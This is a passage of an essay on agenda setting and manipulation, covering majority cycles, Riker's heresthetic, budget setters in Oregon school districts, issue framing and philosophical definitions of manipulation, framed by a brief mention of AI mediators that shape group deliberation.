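# Can a Group Be Manipulated When None of Its Members Is? Agenda Setting, Issue Selection and AI Mediators

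## The question and the concepts it needs

Agenda setting means deciding which options a group votes on and in what order. Political scientists study it as a form of power, because the person who sets the agenda can often pick the result without lying to anyone or changing anyone's mind. Philosophers who write about manipulation have mostly considered how one person influences another's thinking. It is unclear what they should say about a chair who gets the desired decision without influencing anyone's thinking. The question is also practical, since some groups now give part of the chair's work to AI mediators, systems that gather a group's opinions and write, select or rank the statements or options the group then considers.

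### Three voters and a chair

Three people have to choose one of three options. They rank them like this:

- Voter 1: A, then B, then C
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A
- Voter 3: C, then A, then B

Suppose they compare the options two at a time by majority vote. A beats B with the votes of voters 1 and 3, B beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of 2 and 3. This pattern is called a majority cycle. Because each option loses to another, the group has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote.

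It still has to decide. A common procedure is to hold two votes, the first between two of the options and the second between the winner and the option left over. Assume sincere voting, which means that at each step people vote for whichever of the options on offer they like better. There are three possible orders:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B (A wins) | A against C | C |
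| B against C (B wins) | B against A | A |
| A against C (C wins) | C against B | B |

The option that enters last wins every time. The agenda is the list of options and the order of the votes, and the agenda setter is the person, body or system that decides them. If the chair of this committee sets the agenda and wants A to win, the chair puts B against C first and brings A in last. *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (Nurmi, 1983) works through the same cycle with three equal groups of voters and shows that a group that controls the agenda can get its favourite this way.

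The chair misleads nobody. The chair could read out all three rankings beforehand, announce the order and explain why it will produce A, and A would still win if everyone kept voting sincerely. But the chair does need to know how the members rank the options to tell which order to choose.

The members have little chance of noticing what has happened from the votes themselves. With three options there are three possible pairings, and the committee votes on only two of them. Nurmi notes that for n options the procedure uses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible comparisons, so ten options take nine votes out of a possible 45. In the three-voter case, the missing vote is the one that would reveal the cycle. Suppose voter 1 had ranked the options A, C, B instead. C would then beat both A and B and be the Condorcet winner. If the committee voted on A against B and then brought in C, every member would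 cast the same votes as in the original case, and C would win again. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether C won because majorities prefer it to each alternative or because it came last. Nurmi calls the first kind of winner "genuine" and the second "accidental".

The two cases differ only when the chair tries another order. If there is a Condorcet winner, the list of options is fixed and everyone votes sincerely, that option wins whatever the order. With a cycle, the order can change the result. The chair cannot always choose the order, however. Under the amendment procedure that some parliaments use, members first vote between a motion and a proposed amendment, and finally between the winner and the status quo. This fixes part of the agenda in advance and, as Nurmi points out, favours the status quo.

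Voters can also look ahead. In the first row of the table, sincere voting ends in C, voter 1's last choice. If voter 1 instead votes for B in the opening round, despite preferring A, then B goes through and beats C, giving voter 1 their second choice. This is strategic voting, in which people consider later rounds when they vote and sometimes vote against their preference in the current one. It requires no control over the agenda, only some idea of what the others will do. The chair can still control the result if all three voters look ahead, because each order still has its own predictable winner. That winner is different from before, however, and a chair who wants C now has to bring in A last.

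Rankings like these could arise if the options were three sites for a library, and voter 1 cared about cost, voter 2 about the journey and voter 3 about space. Each of these is an issue dimension, a consideration by which people compare the options. If all three voters went by cost alone, and all preferred the cheaper site, they would rank the sites identically and there would be no cycle. But the American political scientist William Riker drew on theorems by Richard McKelvey to argue that when a decision allows several standards of judgment, it is almost certain that no option will beat all the others. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) starts from this claim to study how people actually win.

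### Heresthetic and rhetoric

Riker called the chair's skill heresthetic, from the Greek for choosing. He was using the term by 1983 and devoted a 1986 book to it, *The Art of Political Manipulation*. The book proceeds by case studies and does not formally define the term. The closest it comes is "structuring the world so you can win", a phrase from its opening pages that Noggle (2021) quotes in *Manipulation in Politics*.

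Riker contrasts heresthetic with rhetoric. A speaker who uses rhetoric argues people into wanting something they didn't want before. Someone who uses heresthetic arranges the situation so that people go along willingly, given what they already want. The chair in the three-voter case uses only heresthetic, since all three voters' rankings are the same at the end of the meeting as at the start.

Real politics tends to mix the two. Riker's main example in the 1984 article is the dispute at the Federal Convention of 1787 over how to choose the American president. The plan under debate gave the choice to the national legislature. Its opponents didn't have the votes for a popular election, so they attacked the plan in two ways. They used rhetoric, arguing that the plan would breed "intrigue", by which the delegates probably meant the manoeuvring that goes into forming a cabinet in a divided parliament.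 Then on 17 July, after the Convention voted to remove the ban on a second term, James McClurg of Virginia moved that the president should serve "during good behavior", in effect for life. The motion lost by four states to six. Riker thinks it worked anyway, because it left delegates who feared intrigue with two unpleasant options if the legislature was to elect the president. They could either forbid re-election or accept something close to a king.

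Riker estimates from James Madison's notes that at least six delegates voted for life tenure against their own preference, which makes the episode a case of strategic voting as well. He suspects that Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania planned the whole sequence, but admits that nobody can verify it. The later votes do show that the delegates came to treat the two matters as linked. They refused to restore the ban on a second term when they took the election away from the legislature two days later, and restored the ban when they gave the election back.

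This is a less clear-cut example than the three-voter committee. The motions changed the delegates' options, but Madison thought many of those who voted for life tenure mainly wanted to alarm the other side, and alarming people is a way of influencing them psychologically.

### The man on the water tower

A story that the philosopher Joel Rudinow published in 1978 shows that the two are distinct. A man named Smith arrives at a psychiatric clinic, says he has had a terrible fight with his wife, and asks to be admitted. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened and this would be an improper use of it. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, say they have talked him down, and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight for observation, which it does.

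Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the police and the admitting officer, but Smith did different things to them. The police now falsely believe that Smith is a suicide risk, while the admitting officer believes nothing false, having heard the whole plan from Smith in advance. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, retells the story with a psychiatrist at the desk and explains why she admits Smith even though she knows exactly what he is doing. Hospital rules require her to admit anyone for whom the police make the request.

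Noggle calls what Smith does to the police psychological manipulation, which is getting one's way by working on a person's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention. He calls what Smith does to the admitting officer situational manipulation, which is getting one's way by changing the options or rules that other people face. If the chair in the three-voter case is a manipulator at all, the manipulation is situational.

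The line between the two is not always this sharp, as two cases in *The Ethics of Manipulation* show. In the first, a man tells a friend that he will end the friendship unless she does as he wishes. On the definition this is situational, because she can no longer both refuse him and keep him as a friend. Yet it seems at least as direct an assault on her state of mind as many deceptions are. In the second, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. He moves an object, but the plot works only because of the false belief it produces. The sensible test is probably how a tactic gets its result. By that test Iago's tactic is psychological, but the friend's threat is still hard to classify. Ordering a series of votes doesn't raise the same difficulty, because the chair needs neither a false belief nor emotional pressure.

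### When nobody chooses differently

Noggle points out that situational manipulation covers two different kinds of tactic. One kind changes the situation so that a person makes a different choice. Smith's admitting officer, who first said no and then said yes, is one example. Another is the wrecking amendment, or poison pill, where opponents of a bill attach something so unattractive to it that its own supporters vote it down. The supporters reason perfectly well, and the opponents count on this, because voting against the amended bill is the right thing for the supporters to do.

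Other tactics change the result without changing anyone's choice. Noggle's example is gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts for advantage. A governing party packs the other side's voters into a few districts, so that the other side wins those districts by huge margins but gets fewer seats overall than its share of the electorate would suggest. Seats can change hands even if every voter supports the same party as last time.

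The chair's choice of order is a tactic of this kind. Different orders put different pairs to a vote, so the ballots differ, but no voter switches sides on any pair. Voter 2, for example, prefers B to C and C to A under every agenda, and votes that way whenever one of those pairs comes up.

Noggle goes further and classes all of Riker's examples as tactics that change only the result, but some of them seem to work by changing votes. *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists poison pill amendments among the tactics Riker studied, and those work by getting legislators to vote differently. The life-tenure motion of 1787 was also meant to change votes. It is safer to say that heresthetic includes both kinds of tactic, and that arranging the order of votes for sincere voters is the clearest case of changing only the result.

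The difference matters for anyone who thinks manipulation needs a victim. In the cases of the admitting officer and the wrecking amendment, we can name a person whose choice the manipulator steered. But in the chair's case, all three voters knew the facts, reasoned soundly and voted as they wished, so if the chair manipulated anyone, it is hard to see who it could be other than the group.

### Is it manipulation, and is it wrong?

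People who argue about the chair are often debating two questions at once. The first is whether the chair's act counts as manipulation, which *The Ethics of Manipulation* calls the identification question. The second is whether the act is wrong, and why, which it calls the evaluation question.

Whether an act is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Imagine an interrogator who plays on the emotions of a captured terrorist to learn where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would call that manipulation, and most would also say he was right to do it. Conversely, someone could deny that gerrymandering manipulates anybody and still condemn it as an illegitimate grab for power, a possibility that Noggle takes seriously. Riker put the word "manipulation" in the title of his book and saw nothing wrong with a chair arranging the votes to win.

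The two questions affect each other. Some philosophers, including Marcia Baron, think any good account of manipulation has to explain the disapproval that the word usually carries. Allen Wood prefers to use the word for objective facts about what someone did, and only then argue about whether it was wrong. Either way, the definition limits what one can say about wrongness. If manipulation meant every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and if it were always wrong, then dressing well for a job interview would be wrong, which hardly anyone believes.

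The evaluation question is awkward for the three voters because whichever option the chair brings about is one voter's last choice, and two of the three would have preferred a particular alternative. If A wins, voters 2 and 3 have a grievance because both prefer C to A. But if the chair had brought about C, voters 1 and 2 would have had the same grievance because both prefer B to C.

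## Three ways to change the result: the order of votes, the list of options and the issues raised

The chair of the three-voter committee could pick the winner because the majorities formed a cycle. A chair can also steer a group that has a Condorcet winner by changing the questions it votes on, controlling which options reach the ballot, or raising an issue that nobody had been considering. Not all of these methods change how anyone votes.

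### A flying club chooses its aircraft

In the 1970s a large flying club had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. Two members, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978), earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly about the remaining options, and the club would settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting.

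A meeting can't compare a few hundred fleets two at a time, so it has to vote on questions that each eliminate many options at once, such as whether to own any large aircraft. Each voter then chooses between two groups of options without knowing which option in a group will win in the end. A Condorcet winner can therefore lose, because it is guaranteed to win only when sincere voters compare the options in pairs.

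Take an invented club of five that can afford one aircraft:

- Members 1 and 2: small, then medium, then large
- Member 3: medium, then small, then large
- Members 4 and 5: large, then medium, then small

Medium would beat small with the votes of members 3, 4 and 5, and large with the votes of 1, 2 and 3, so it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the chair begins by asking whether to buy the medium aircraft, and members say yes only if it is their favourite. The proposal loses four to one. The club then chooses between small and large, and small wins three to two. If the chair had begun by asking about the large aircraft, it would have lost three to two, and medium would then have beaten small.

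Here the order does affect how some people vote. Members 4 and 5 vote against medium under the first agenda, when a large aircraft is still possible, and for it under the second, when it no longer is, although their opinion of medium is the same. They could have avoided their last choice under the first agenda by voting for medium at the start, but only if they had known that small would beat large. So this chair, unlike the one in the three-voter committee, relies on members not knowing each other's rankings or not looking ahead.

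Plott and Levine designed an agenda for the real club to produce a particular result, and the club chose a fleet that Plott and Levine favoured. They then ran laboratory experiments on committees. They concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly what the influence depended on.

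Plott was still working on the question almost forty years later. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) imagine an administrator who wants a committee of ten to choose a particular one of fifteen options. The administrator knows something of the members' preferences, perhaps from private conversations, but can't bribe anyone or take any option out of consideration. The administrator can, however, set up two subcommittees and decide who sits on each, who chairs it, which of the options it considers and which one counts as its choice if it fails to agree. Each subcommittee picks an option by majority vote, and then the whole committee chooses between the two.

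Suppose, for example, that the administrator wants option T, but most of the committee prefers R. The administrator sends R to a subcommittee where a majority likes S even better, and sends T to one that will choose it. The full committee then votes on T against S. If most members prefer T to S, T wins without the full committee ever voting on T against R.

Plott and Merlob tested this in a series of experiments. They kept the options and the set of possible preferences the same, varied which participants held which preferences, and built an organisation to reach each target. The groups tended to choose the target. The participants also thought the process was fair, although they didn't know what the administrator was trying to do or what the structure implied. Plott and Merlob accept that an informed committee might strongly reject both the aim and the method, so the participants' verdict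 is weak evidence that the process was fair, but it does show that people can take part in such a process without noticing anything wrong. The design also depends on keeping the two subcommittees apart, since members who could talk to the other subcommittee might form a coalition and vote with the final round in mind.

### A budget that voters can only accept or refuse

Someone who controls the list of options can change the result with a single round of voting. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) describe an agenda setter, such as a school board, that proposes a budget to the voters. If a majority votes yes, the budget passes. If not, spending goes to a fallback level that is set by law and that the board can't change. In the basic model, the board wants the largest budget it can get and knows what the voters want, and everyone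 votes.

Suppose five voters have ideal budgets of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each prefers a budget closer to their ideal to one further away. The fallback budget is 20. The Condorcet winner is 50, and if anyone could propose any budget, a series of votes would tend to end there. But only the setter can make a proposal, and the setter proposes 79.

The voter whose ideal is 50 votes yes, because 79 is 29 too much and 20 is 30 too little. The voters at 60 and 70 also vote yes, since 20 is even further from their ideals. The voters at 30 and 40 vote no, and the proposal passes by three to two. The approved budget is above every member's ideal, and all five voters would rather have 70 than 79.

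No cycle is involved. The voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each has one ideal point and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. When all the options lie on one scale and preferences have this shape, majorities don't go round in circles. The setter's power comes from the gap between the fallback and what the middle voter wants. In this example the highest budget that can pass is just under twice the middle voter's ideal, minus the fallback:

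| Fallback | Largest whole-number budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 20 | 79 |
| 40 | 59 |
| 50 or more | None above the fallback |

Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version, which doesn't require voters to dislike overspending and underspending equally. Any voter who prefers a large proposal to a smaller fallback will still prefer it if the fallback drops, so lowering the fallback never loses the setter a vote. As long as the fallback starts below the median ideal, lowering it lets the setter pass a budget at least as large as before.

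A rule meant to protect voters can therefore hurt them. If the board needs approval for all its spending, a no vote leaves the schools with nothing, and the board can use this as a threat. If the law allowed the board in the example to spend 40 without asking, the most it could get from a vote would be 59, which four of the five voters would prefer to 79. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same worry about a proposal then before Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero. They thought a zero base might strengthen an agency if a majority was unwilling to let its programme end.

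The setter may be acting in good faith. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the community. The result is much the same if the setter wants a large but limited budget. A setter whose ideal is 70 can propose exactly 70 and win, again by three to two.

The setter changed how the voters at 50 and 60 voted by limiting their options. They voted for 79, but would have voted against it if the alternative had been 50. They could have known every fact in this example and still voted the same way. Their position is a little like that of the admitting officer in Rudinow's story, who took Smith in because the rules left her no better choice. But Smith created the emergency, whereas this setter found a bad fallback already in place and kept a better option off the ballot.

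A setter can also change the result by adding an option. In an example from Nurmi, a group chooses by plurality, so the option with the most first-choice votes wins. Four voters put A first, three put C first and the rest put B first, and A wins. One of C's supporters then introduces D, which two of A's four supporters prefer to A. That leaves A with two votes, and C wins with three. B loses both times, although it would have beaten every other option in a two-way vote. The two voters who switched to D were voting sincerely, since D was their favourite. A wrecking amendment can divide a bill's supporters in a similar way. Opponents of a 1956 American school-aid bill saw this happen with the Powell amendment, which proposed to deny the money to segregated schools.

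### The evidence from Oregon's schools

Oregon offered a way to test Romer and Rosenthal's setter model. The state let each school district spend a fallback amount without a vote, based on the district's spending in 1916 and increased by 6 per cent for every year since. Some districts had a high fallback and many had one of zero, for reasons that had little to do with what their residents wanted in the 1970s. According to the model, districts with a low fallback should spend more, whereas the fallback should make no difference if boards propose what the median voter wants.

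Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about 211 dollars per student to keep its schools open. Districts that would have had just under that amount after a no vote proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than those that would have had just over it, other things being equal. The threat of closure was real, because some Oregon districts had failed to pass a budget and had closed their schools for several months.

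Voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal. But in 16 of those districts the board proposed the same figure again, and in three it asked for slightly more. All 111 districts had passed a budget by the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rises as closure gets nearer, and that some people who voted no the first time may change their minds, which would give a board less reason to compromise.

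Voters in the model know what will happen if they vote no, but Oregon's voters apparently did not. The state gave districts an average of about 229 dollars per student in aid, and Ladha and colleagues found that people voted almost as if this money did not exist. Because the aid counted towards the fallback, voters thought a no vote would leave the schools worse off than it really would. With the aid included, nearly every district would have been above the closure line. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a bad fallback helps the setter, but part of what helped Oregon's boards was the voters' false belief, which the boards may not have caused.

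Later evidence gives stronger support for the role of the fallback, but is more mixed on voters' ignorance. In 1987 Oregon introduced a "safety net", which let districts fall back on at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat. This is probably the best support for the model, because the state changed the fallback itself, which is supposed to give the setter power. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, by Stevens and Mason (1996), examined Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 and also found that large districts relied on low fallback budgets. But those districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas Ladha and colleagues had found that aid was added to spending with no cut in local taxes.

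Setters don't always have this power, or don't always use it fully. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York and found that large districts behaved more like the budget-maximising board in the model, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted.

### Nerve gas and the Constitution

The most famous of Riker's cases about raising a new issue concerns Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington State. The American government wanted to move nerve gas from Okinawa through his state, under an agreement with Japan, and everyone expected the Senate to approve. As Körösényi retells it in *Stuck in Escher's staircase. Leadership, manipulation and democracy*, the obvious objection was the danger to local people, but senators from other states don't usually care much about that. Magnuson argued instead that the President had ignored the Senate's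 right to approve the agreement first. That mattered a great deal to senators who had no strong feelings about gas in Washington State, and they passed Magnuson's amendment to block the transfer.

Magnuson gave senators a second issue dimension on which to judge the same shipment, so he didn't have to convince anyone that the gas was more dangerous than they thought. This account depends on Riker's reading of why senators voted as they did, which a record of votes can't confirm.

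An invented case makes the mechanism easier to follow. Five members of a housing co-operative are deciding whether to replace their old boiler with a heat pump, and the secretary decides what the meeting will discuss. Each member gives the proposal a score on each issue, adds up the scores for the issues discussed, and votes yes if the total is above zero. At first they discuss only cost:

| Member | Cost | Noise | Air quality |
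|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

If the members consider only cost, the proposal passes by three votes to two. The secretary, who opposes it, then correctly points out that the pump will hum at night outside member 2's bedroom. Member 2's total falls from +1 to −1, and the proposal fails by three votes to two. The secretary doesn't mention that getting rid of the boiler would improve the air in member 4's flat, which matters a lot to member 4, who has asthma. If someone had brought this up, member 4's total would have risen from −1 to +1, and the proposal would have passed with the votes of members 1, 3 and 4.

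The secretary has told no lies. The pump really will be noisy, and it is reasonable for member 2 to vote against it for that reason. Member 4 hasn't reasoned badly either, but has reasoned from an incomplete set of considerations. Unlike the order of votes in the three-voter committee, this method works by influencing members' thinking. It changes member 2's vote by adding a consideration and keeps member 4's vote the same by leaving one out.

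Selecting issues this way works only if the members wouldn't have thought of the issues themselves. If member 4 was already thinking about air quality, the secretary's failure to mention it wouldn't change the vote. Experiments on emphasis suggest that people often give more weight to whatever a speaker stresses, but the size of that effect is a separate question. The choice of issues also matters. Of these combinations, only cost and noise without air quality defeats the proposal. Discussing cost and air quality without noise would have produced a four-to-one vote in favour.

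With only three issues on the list, it seems right to say that discussing every true issue gives the correct result and that the secretary prevented it. In a real co-operative, there might be a fourth issue that turned member 3 against the pump and a fifth that won member 5 over, and it's not obvious where the list should stop. But this doesn't excuse the secretary for picking noise and leaving out air quality, because the secretary knew what each would do to the vote.

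### Do the voters still want the same things?

Heresthetic is supposed to leave people's preferences unchanged. Whether raising an issue does so depends on what counts as a change in preferences.

In *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners*, Drew and Fahey (2018) expect raising a new issue to be easier than using rhetoric. Rhetoric, as they see it, asks people to change their position on an issue and so to admit that they were wrong. A new issue lets them keep all their opinions and apply a different one, and Drew and Fahey think people like hearing that they were right. In their main example, Australia's governing Liberal-National coalition had repeatedly lost arguments over cutting school funding when it talked about the need to live within one's means. In 2017 it called the cuts fair because they would fall on privileged schools, and it won. Drew and Fahey think the new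 framing appealed to a belief in fairness that voters already held. That may be so, but cuts aimed at privileged schools are also a different policy, and a single case can't show whether the framing or the policy changed the result.

Körösényi disagrees with the claim that voters' preferences stay fixed. In his view, Magnuson rearranged the preferences of any senator who supported the shipment before the speech and opposed it afterwards. Körösényi also argues that preferences don't exist apart from a context. What people want from a political decision depends partly on what they think it is about, and politicians compete to define that.

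The heat pump example suggests that both sides are partly right. The secretary doesn't change member 2's scores for the pump, which are +1 on cost and −2 on noise, but does change member 2's overall preference from the pump to the boiler. Raising an issue therefore changes preferences if "preference" means the overall ranking, but not if it means the scores on each issue. The ranking decides the vote, so it would be misleading to say that the secretary affected only how the group counted its votes. Körösényi's broader claim needs more evidence. People may have no settled view on some questions until somebody frames them, but the example works just as well when everyone's scores are settled in advance.

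Drew and Fahey also give tactical advice that closely fits the heat pump case. A politician who has found a winning issue should secure a quick, hard-to-reverse decision before the other side raises another issue. In the co-operative, that means calling the vote before anyone mentions the air. They add that the message is better received when it comes from an apparently independent expert, and best of all from an expert friendly to the other side. The method then relies on whom people trust, which brings it much closer to rhetoric.

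New issues and new options are also hard to separate in practice, as Riker accepted. Magnuson's amendment gave senators both a new reason to object and something new to vote for.

### How far a setter can go

Adding issue dimensions also gives more power to whoever controls the list and the order. Suppose three people have to divide 100 pounds by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. The third person is the chair and makes all the proposals. The current division is almost equal:

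| Stage | Person 1 | Person 2 | Chair | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current division | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Persons 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 51 | 0 | 49 | Person 1 and the chair |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 99 | Person 2 and the chair |

Each proposal gives two people more than they have at that moment, so it passes if everyone votes sincerely. After three votes, the chair has gone from 34 pounds to 99. The first step is clever because the chair gives up everything to set the other two against each other.

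Richard McKelvey proved in 1976, and in a more general form in 1979, that in a very wide range of cases the setter can start from any option and reach any other through a series of majority votes. Nurmi sets out the conditions. The options must form a continuous space with several dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, and a small change in policy must not cause a sudden jump in how much any voter likes it. Every option must lose to at least one other in a majority vote. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to propose new options, and the voters must vote sincerely each time.

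The number of issues affects whether there is an undefeated option. On a single scale with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's ideal is always undefeated. Work by Norman Schofield, which Nurmi cites, shows that with enough dimensions there is usually no such option. Raising a new issue can therefore turn a group with a stable answer into one that an agenda setter can lead to almost any outcome.

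"Anywhere" includes places that nobody wants to go. Nurmi describes an agenda of four options where the group ends up with one that every single voter likes less than another option it had already rejected. These rankings produce that result:

- Voter 1: B, A, D, C
- Voter 2: C, B, A, D
- Voter 3: A, D, C, B

The group votes on A against B, then on the winner against C, then on that winner against D. Each time, the majority votes for the option it prefers, so B beats A, C beats B, and D beats C. D wins, although all three voters prefer A to D.

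Voters who look ahead can avoid this. In the second vote, voter 2 can see that C would lose to D in the final round, and so votes for B despite liking C best. B then wins that vote and beats D. The uncovered set describes how much protection this foresight gives. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and the uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. Here A covers D, because A beats both D and C, the only option that D beats. The uncovered set is therefore A, B and C. If the group follows the amendment procedure, knows the whole agenda in advance and votes strategically, the result always comes from this set. The setter may still have some choice within it, but can no longer get D.

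Two later results weaken this limit on setters, which had seemed serious for some time. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) point out in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that the theory had considered only amendment agendas, although Congress and other legislatures often use other kinds. When they included all the kinds of agenda that ordinary parliamentary practice permits, the agenda had more influence on the result, even with strategic voters.

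Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, go further by studying a setter who makes one proposal at a time instead of announcing an agenda at the start. The setter chooses each proposal in light of what earlier votes have left in place, and can't make binding promises about later ones. Although the voters are sophisticated and know all this, the setter's favourite outcome wins in every equilibrium and from every starting point. The proof needs a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds in many settings with a rich range of policies, including the division of money.

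A setter is hard to stop when the group is dividing money. As long as someone else holds any of the 100 pounds, the chair can propose taking some from that person and sharing it with the third, and two of the three will gain. In the budget example, the setter has no similar proposal that would pass once spending stands at 50, because three of the five voters will oppose any increase. A group is safest from its setter when the decision lies on one scale and the fallback is already close to what the median voter wants.

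These theorems describe what a setter could do, and few human chairs know every member's preferences in the detail that McKelvey's result requires. The voters in Ali and colleagues' model also cannot make proposals. If even one voter could propose 50 in the budget example, that would be enough to defeat the offer of 79.

| What the setter controls | What changes in the participants | What changes only in the count |
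|---|---|---|
| Order of two-way votes, with sincere voting | Nothing. Everyone takes the same side on any given pair. | Which pairs the group votes on, and so which majority decides |
| Order of votes on groups of options | What they are hoping for when they vote no. Their rankings stay the same. | Which options are still available for the last vote |
| List of options | Which available option is best for them. Their rankings stay the same. | Where votes go when an option is missing, or how they split when there is an extra one |
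| Issues raised | Which considerations they weigh, and so possibly how they rank the options | Nothing. The total changes because somebody's vote has changed. |

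## The view that only a person's reasoning can be manipulated

Most philosophers who define manipulation describe something that happens in one person's thinking. The manipulator deceives the victim, plays on their feelings, or wears them down until they give in. The chair who arranges the order of votes for three sincere voters does none of this, so by these definitions the chair manipulates nobody. There is a good case for accepting that conclusion, though one could instead call it a fault in the definitions.

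### Why keep the word for what happens in a mind

Manipulation gets a lot of attention in medical ethics because, as *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains, most people in that field think it makes consent invalid. If a surgeon exaggerates the danger of waiting and the patient then agrees to an operation, the surgeon still lacks proper permission. Similarly, if the chair had lied to voter 2 about option B, there would be a reason to set voter 2's ballot aside. But when the chair has only chosen the order of the votes, there is no reason to set any ballot aside. Voter 2 prefers B to C and voted that way. The members can ask for a different procedure without claiming that anything was wrong with their votes.

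The remedy is different too. The victim of a trick can usually recover by learning the truth, but the three voters would also have to stop voting sincerely.

Another worry is that the word "manipulation" would cover too much if changing someone's options were enough for it. A café that stops serving soup changes what its customers eat for lunch, and a government that taxes petrol changes how people travel. Both would count as manipulation, and so would armed robbery, because the robber takes away the option of keeping both your wallet and your health. Joseph Raz, in a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Anyone who rejects this distinction needs another way to tell manipulation from robbery or taxation.

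Claudia Mills draws a similar line. You can get someone to do something by changing the external facts of their choice or by changing how the choice looks to them. Mills accepts that some writers call both manipulation, but prefers to keep the word for morally problematic cases of the second kind. People who use the word more widely needn't adopt this usage, but the points about consent and remedies give them a reason to, because they show that the two kinds of influence call for different responses.

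Noggle describes the difference in terms of autonomy. Psychological manipulation damages a person's autonomy while they are making up their mind, whereas situational manipulation lets them make up their mind properly and then removes an option they might have chosen. The three-voter case hardly fits even the second description. All three options reach the ballot, and although the members never vote on one of the pairs, they act on every preference the chair asks them about.

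### Bypassing, trickery, pressure and mistakes

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation does to a mind. One common idea is that it bypasses reason, as subliminal adverts are popularly imagined to do. Taken literally, this excludes nagging and guilt trips, because their victims are still thinking. If "bypassing reason" means any influence that isn't an argument, it includes far too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the example of a friendly pat on the shoulder for a struggling colleague, which offers no reasons but which nobody would call manipulation.

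In more recent versions of this view, manipulation uses a person's reason but makes it go wrong. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo, writing in 2025, says that manipulators intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator's plan depends on the victim's ability to reason. He thinks this also makes manipulation wrong, because it turns the victim's own capacity to act for reasons into a tool for someone else.

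Trickery accounts broaden the idea of deception. For Mills, a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good" and knows that they are bad. Noggle argued in a 1996 paper that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. Anne Barnhill's definition is similar, but adds that falling short is typically not in the person's own interest. Iago fits all three accounts, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. A child who nags a parent for a phone does not, because the parent knows exactly what the child is doing.

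Pressure accounts are better at explaining nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Marcia Baron writes about threats that differ from coercion mainly in being easier to resist, and Allen Wood also discusses manipulation by pressure. Most of these writers think pressure is only one way to manipulate people. Cohen doubts that the amount of pressure is what matters. If a bored rich man offers you a million dollars for your shoes, you may find him harder to refuse than a gang member who threatens to beat you up for them. Yet the gang member coerces you, while the rich man at most manipulates you.

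Noggle's 2025 book tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while in pressure it is akrasia, or acting against your own better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop a child's nagging.

None of this describes the chair of the three-voter committee. The members think about each pair and vote for the option they prefer, so the chair hasn't bypassed their reason. The chair doesn't need to offer them any reasons, good or bad, and no member faces a penalty for voting either way. Nobody has to act against their better judgement. Like the plans of Renzo's manipulators, the chair's plan depends on the members' reasoning, but it doesn't require them to reason badly. If they start looking ahead, the chair can choose a different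 order.

### Where the answer is less clear

The accounts agree less easily about the invented flying club. Its chair got the small aircraft only because members 4 and 5 didn't see that voting against the medium one would leave them with their last choice.

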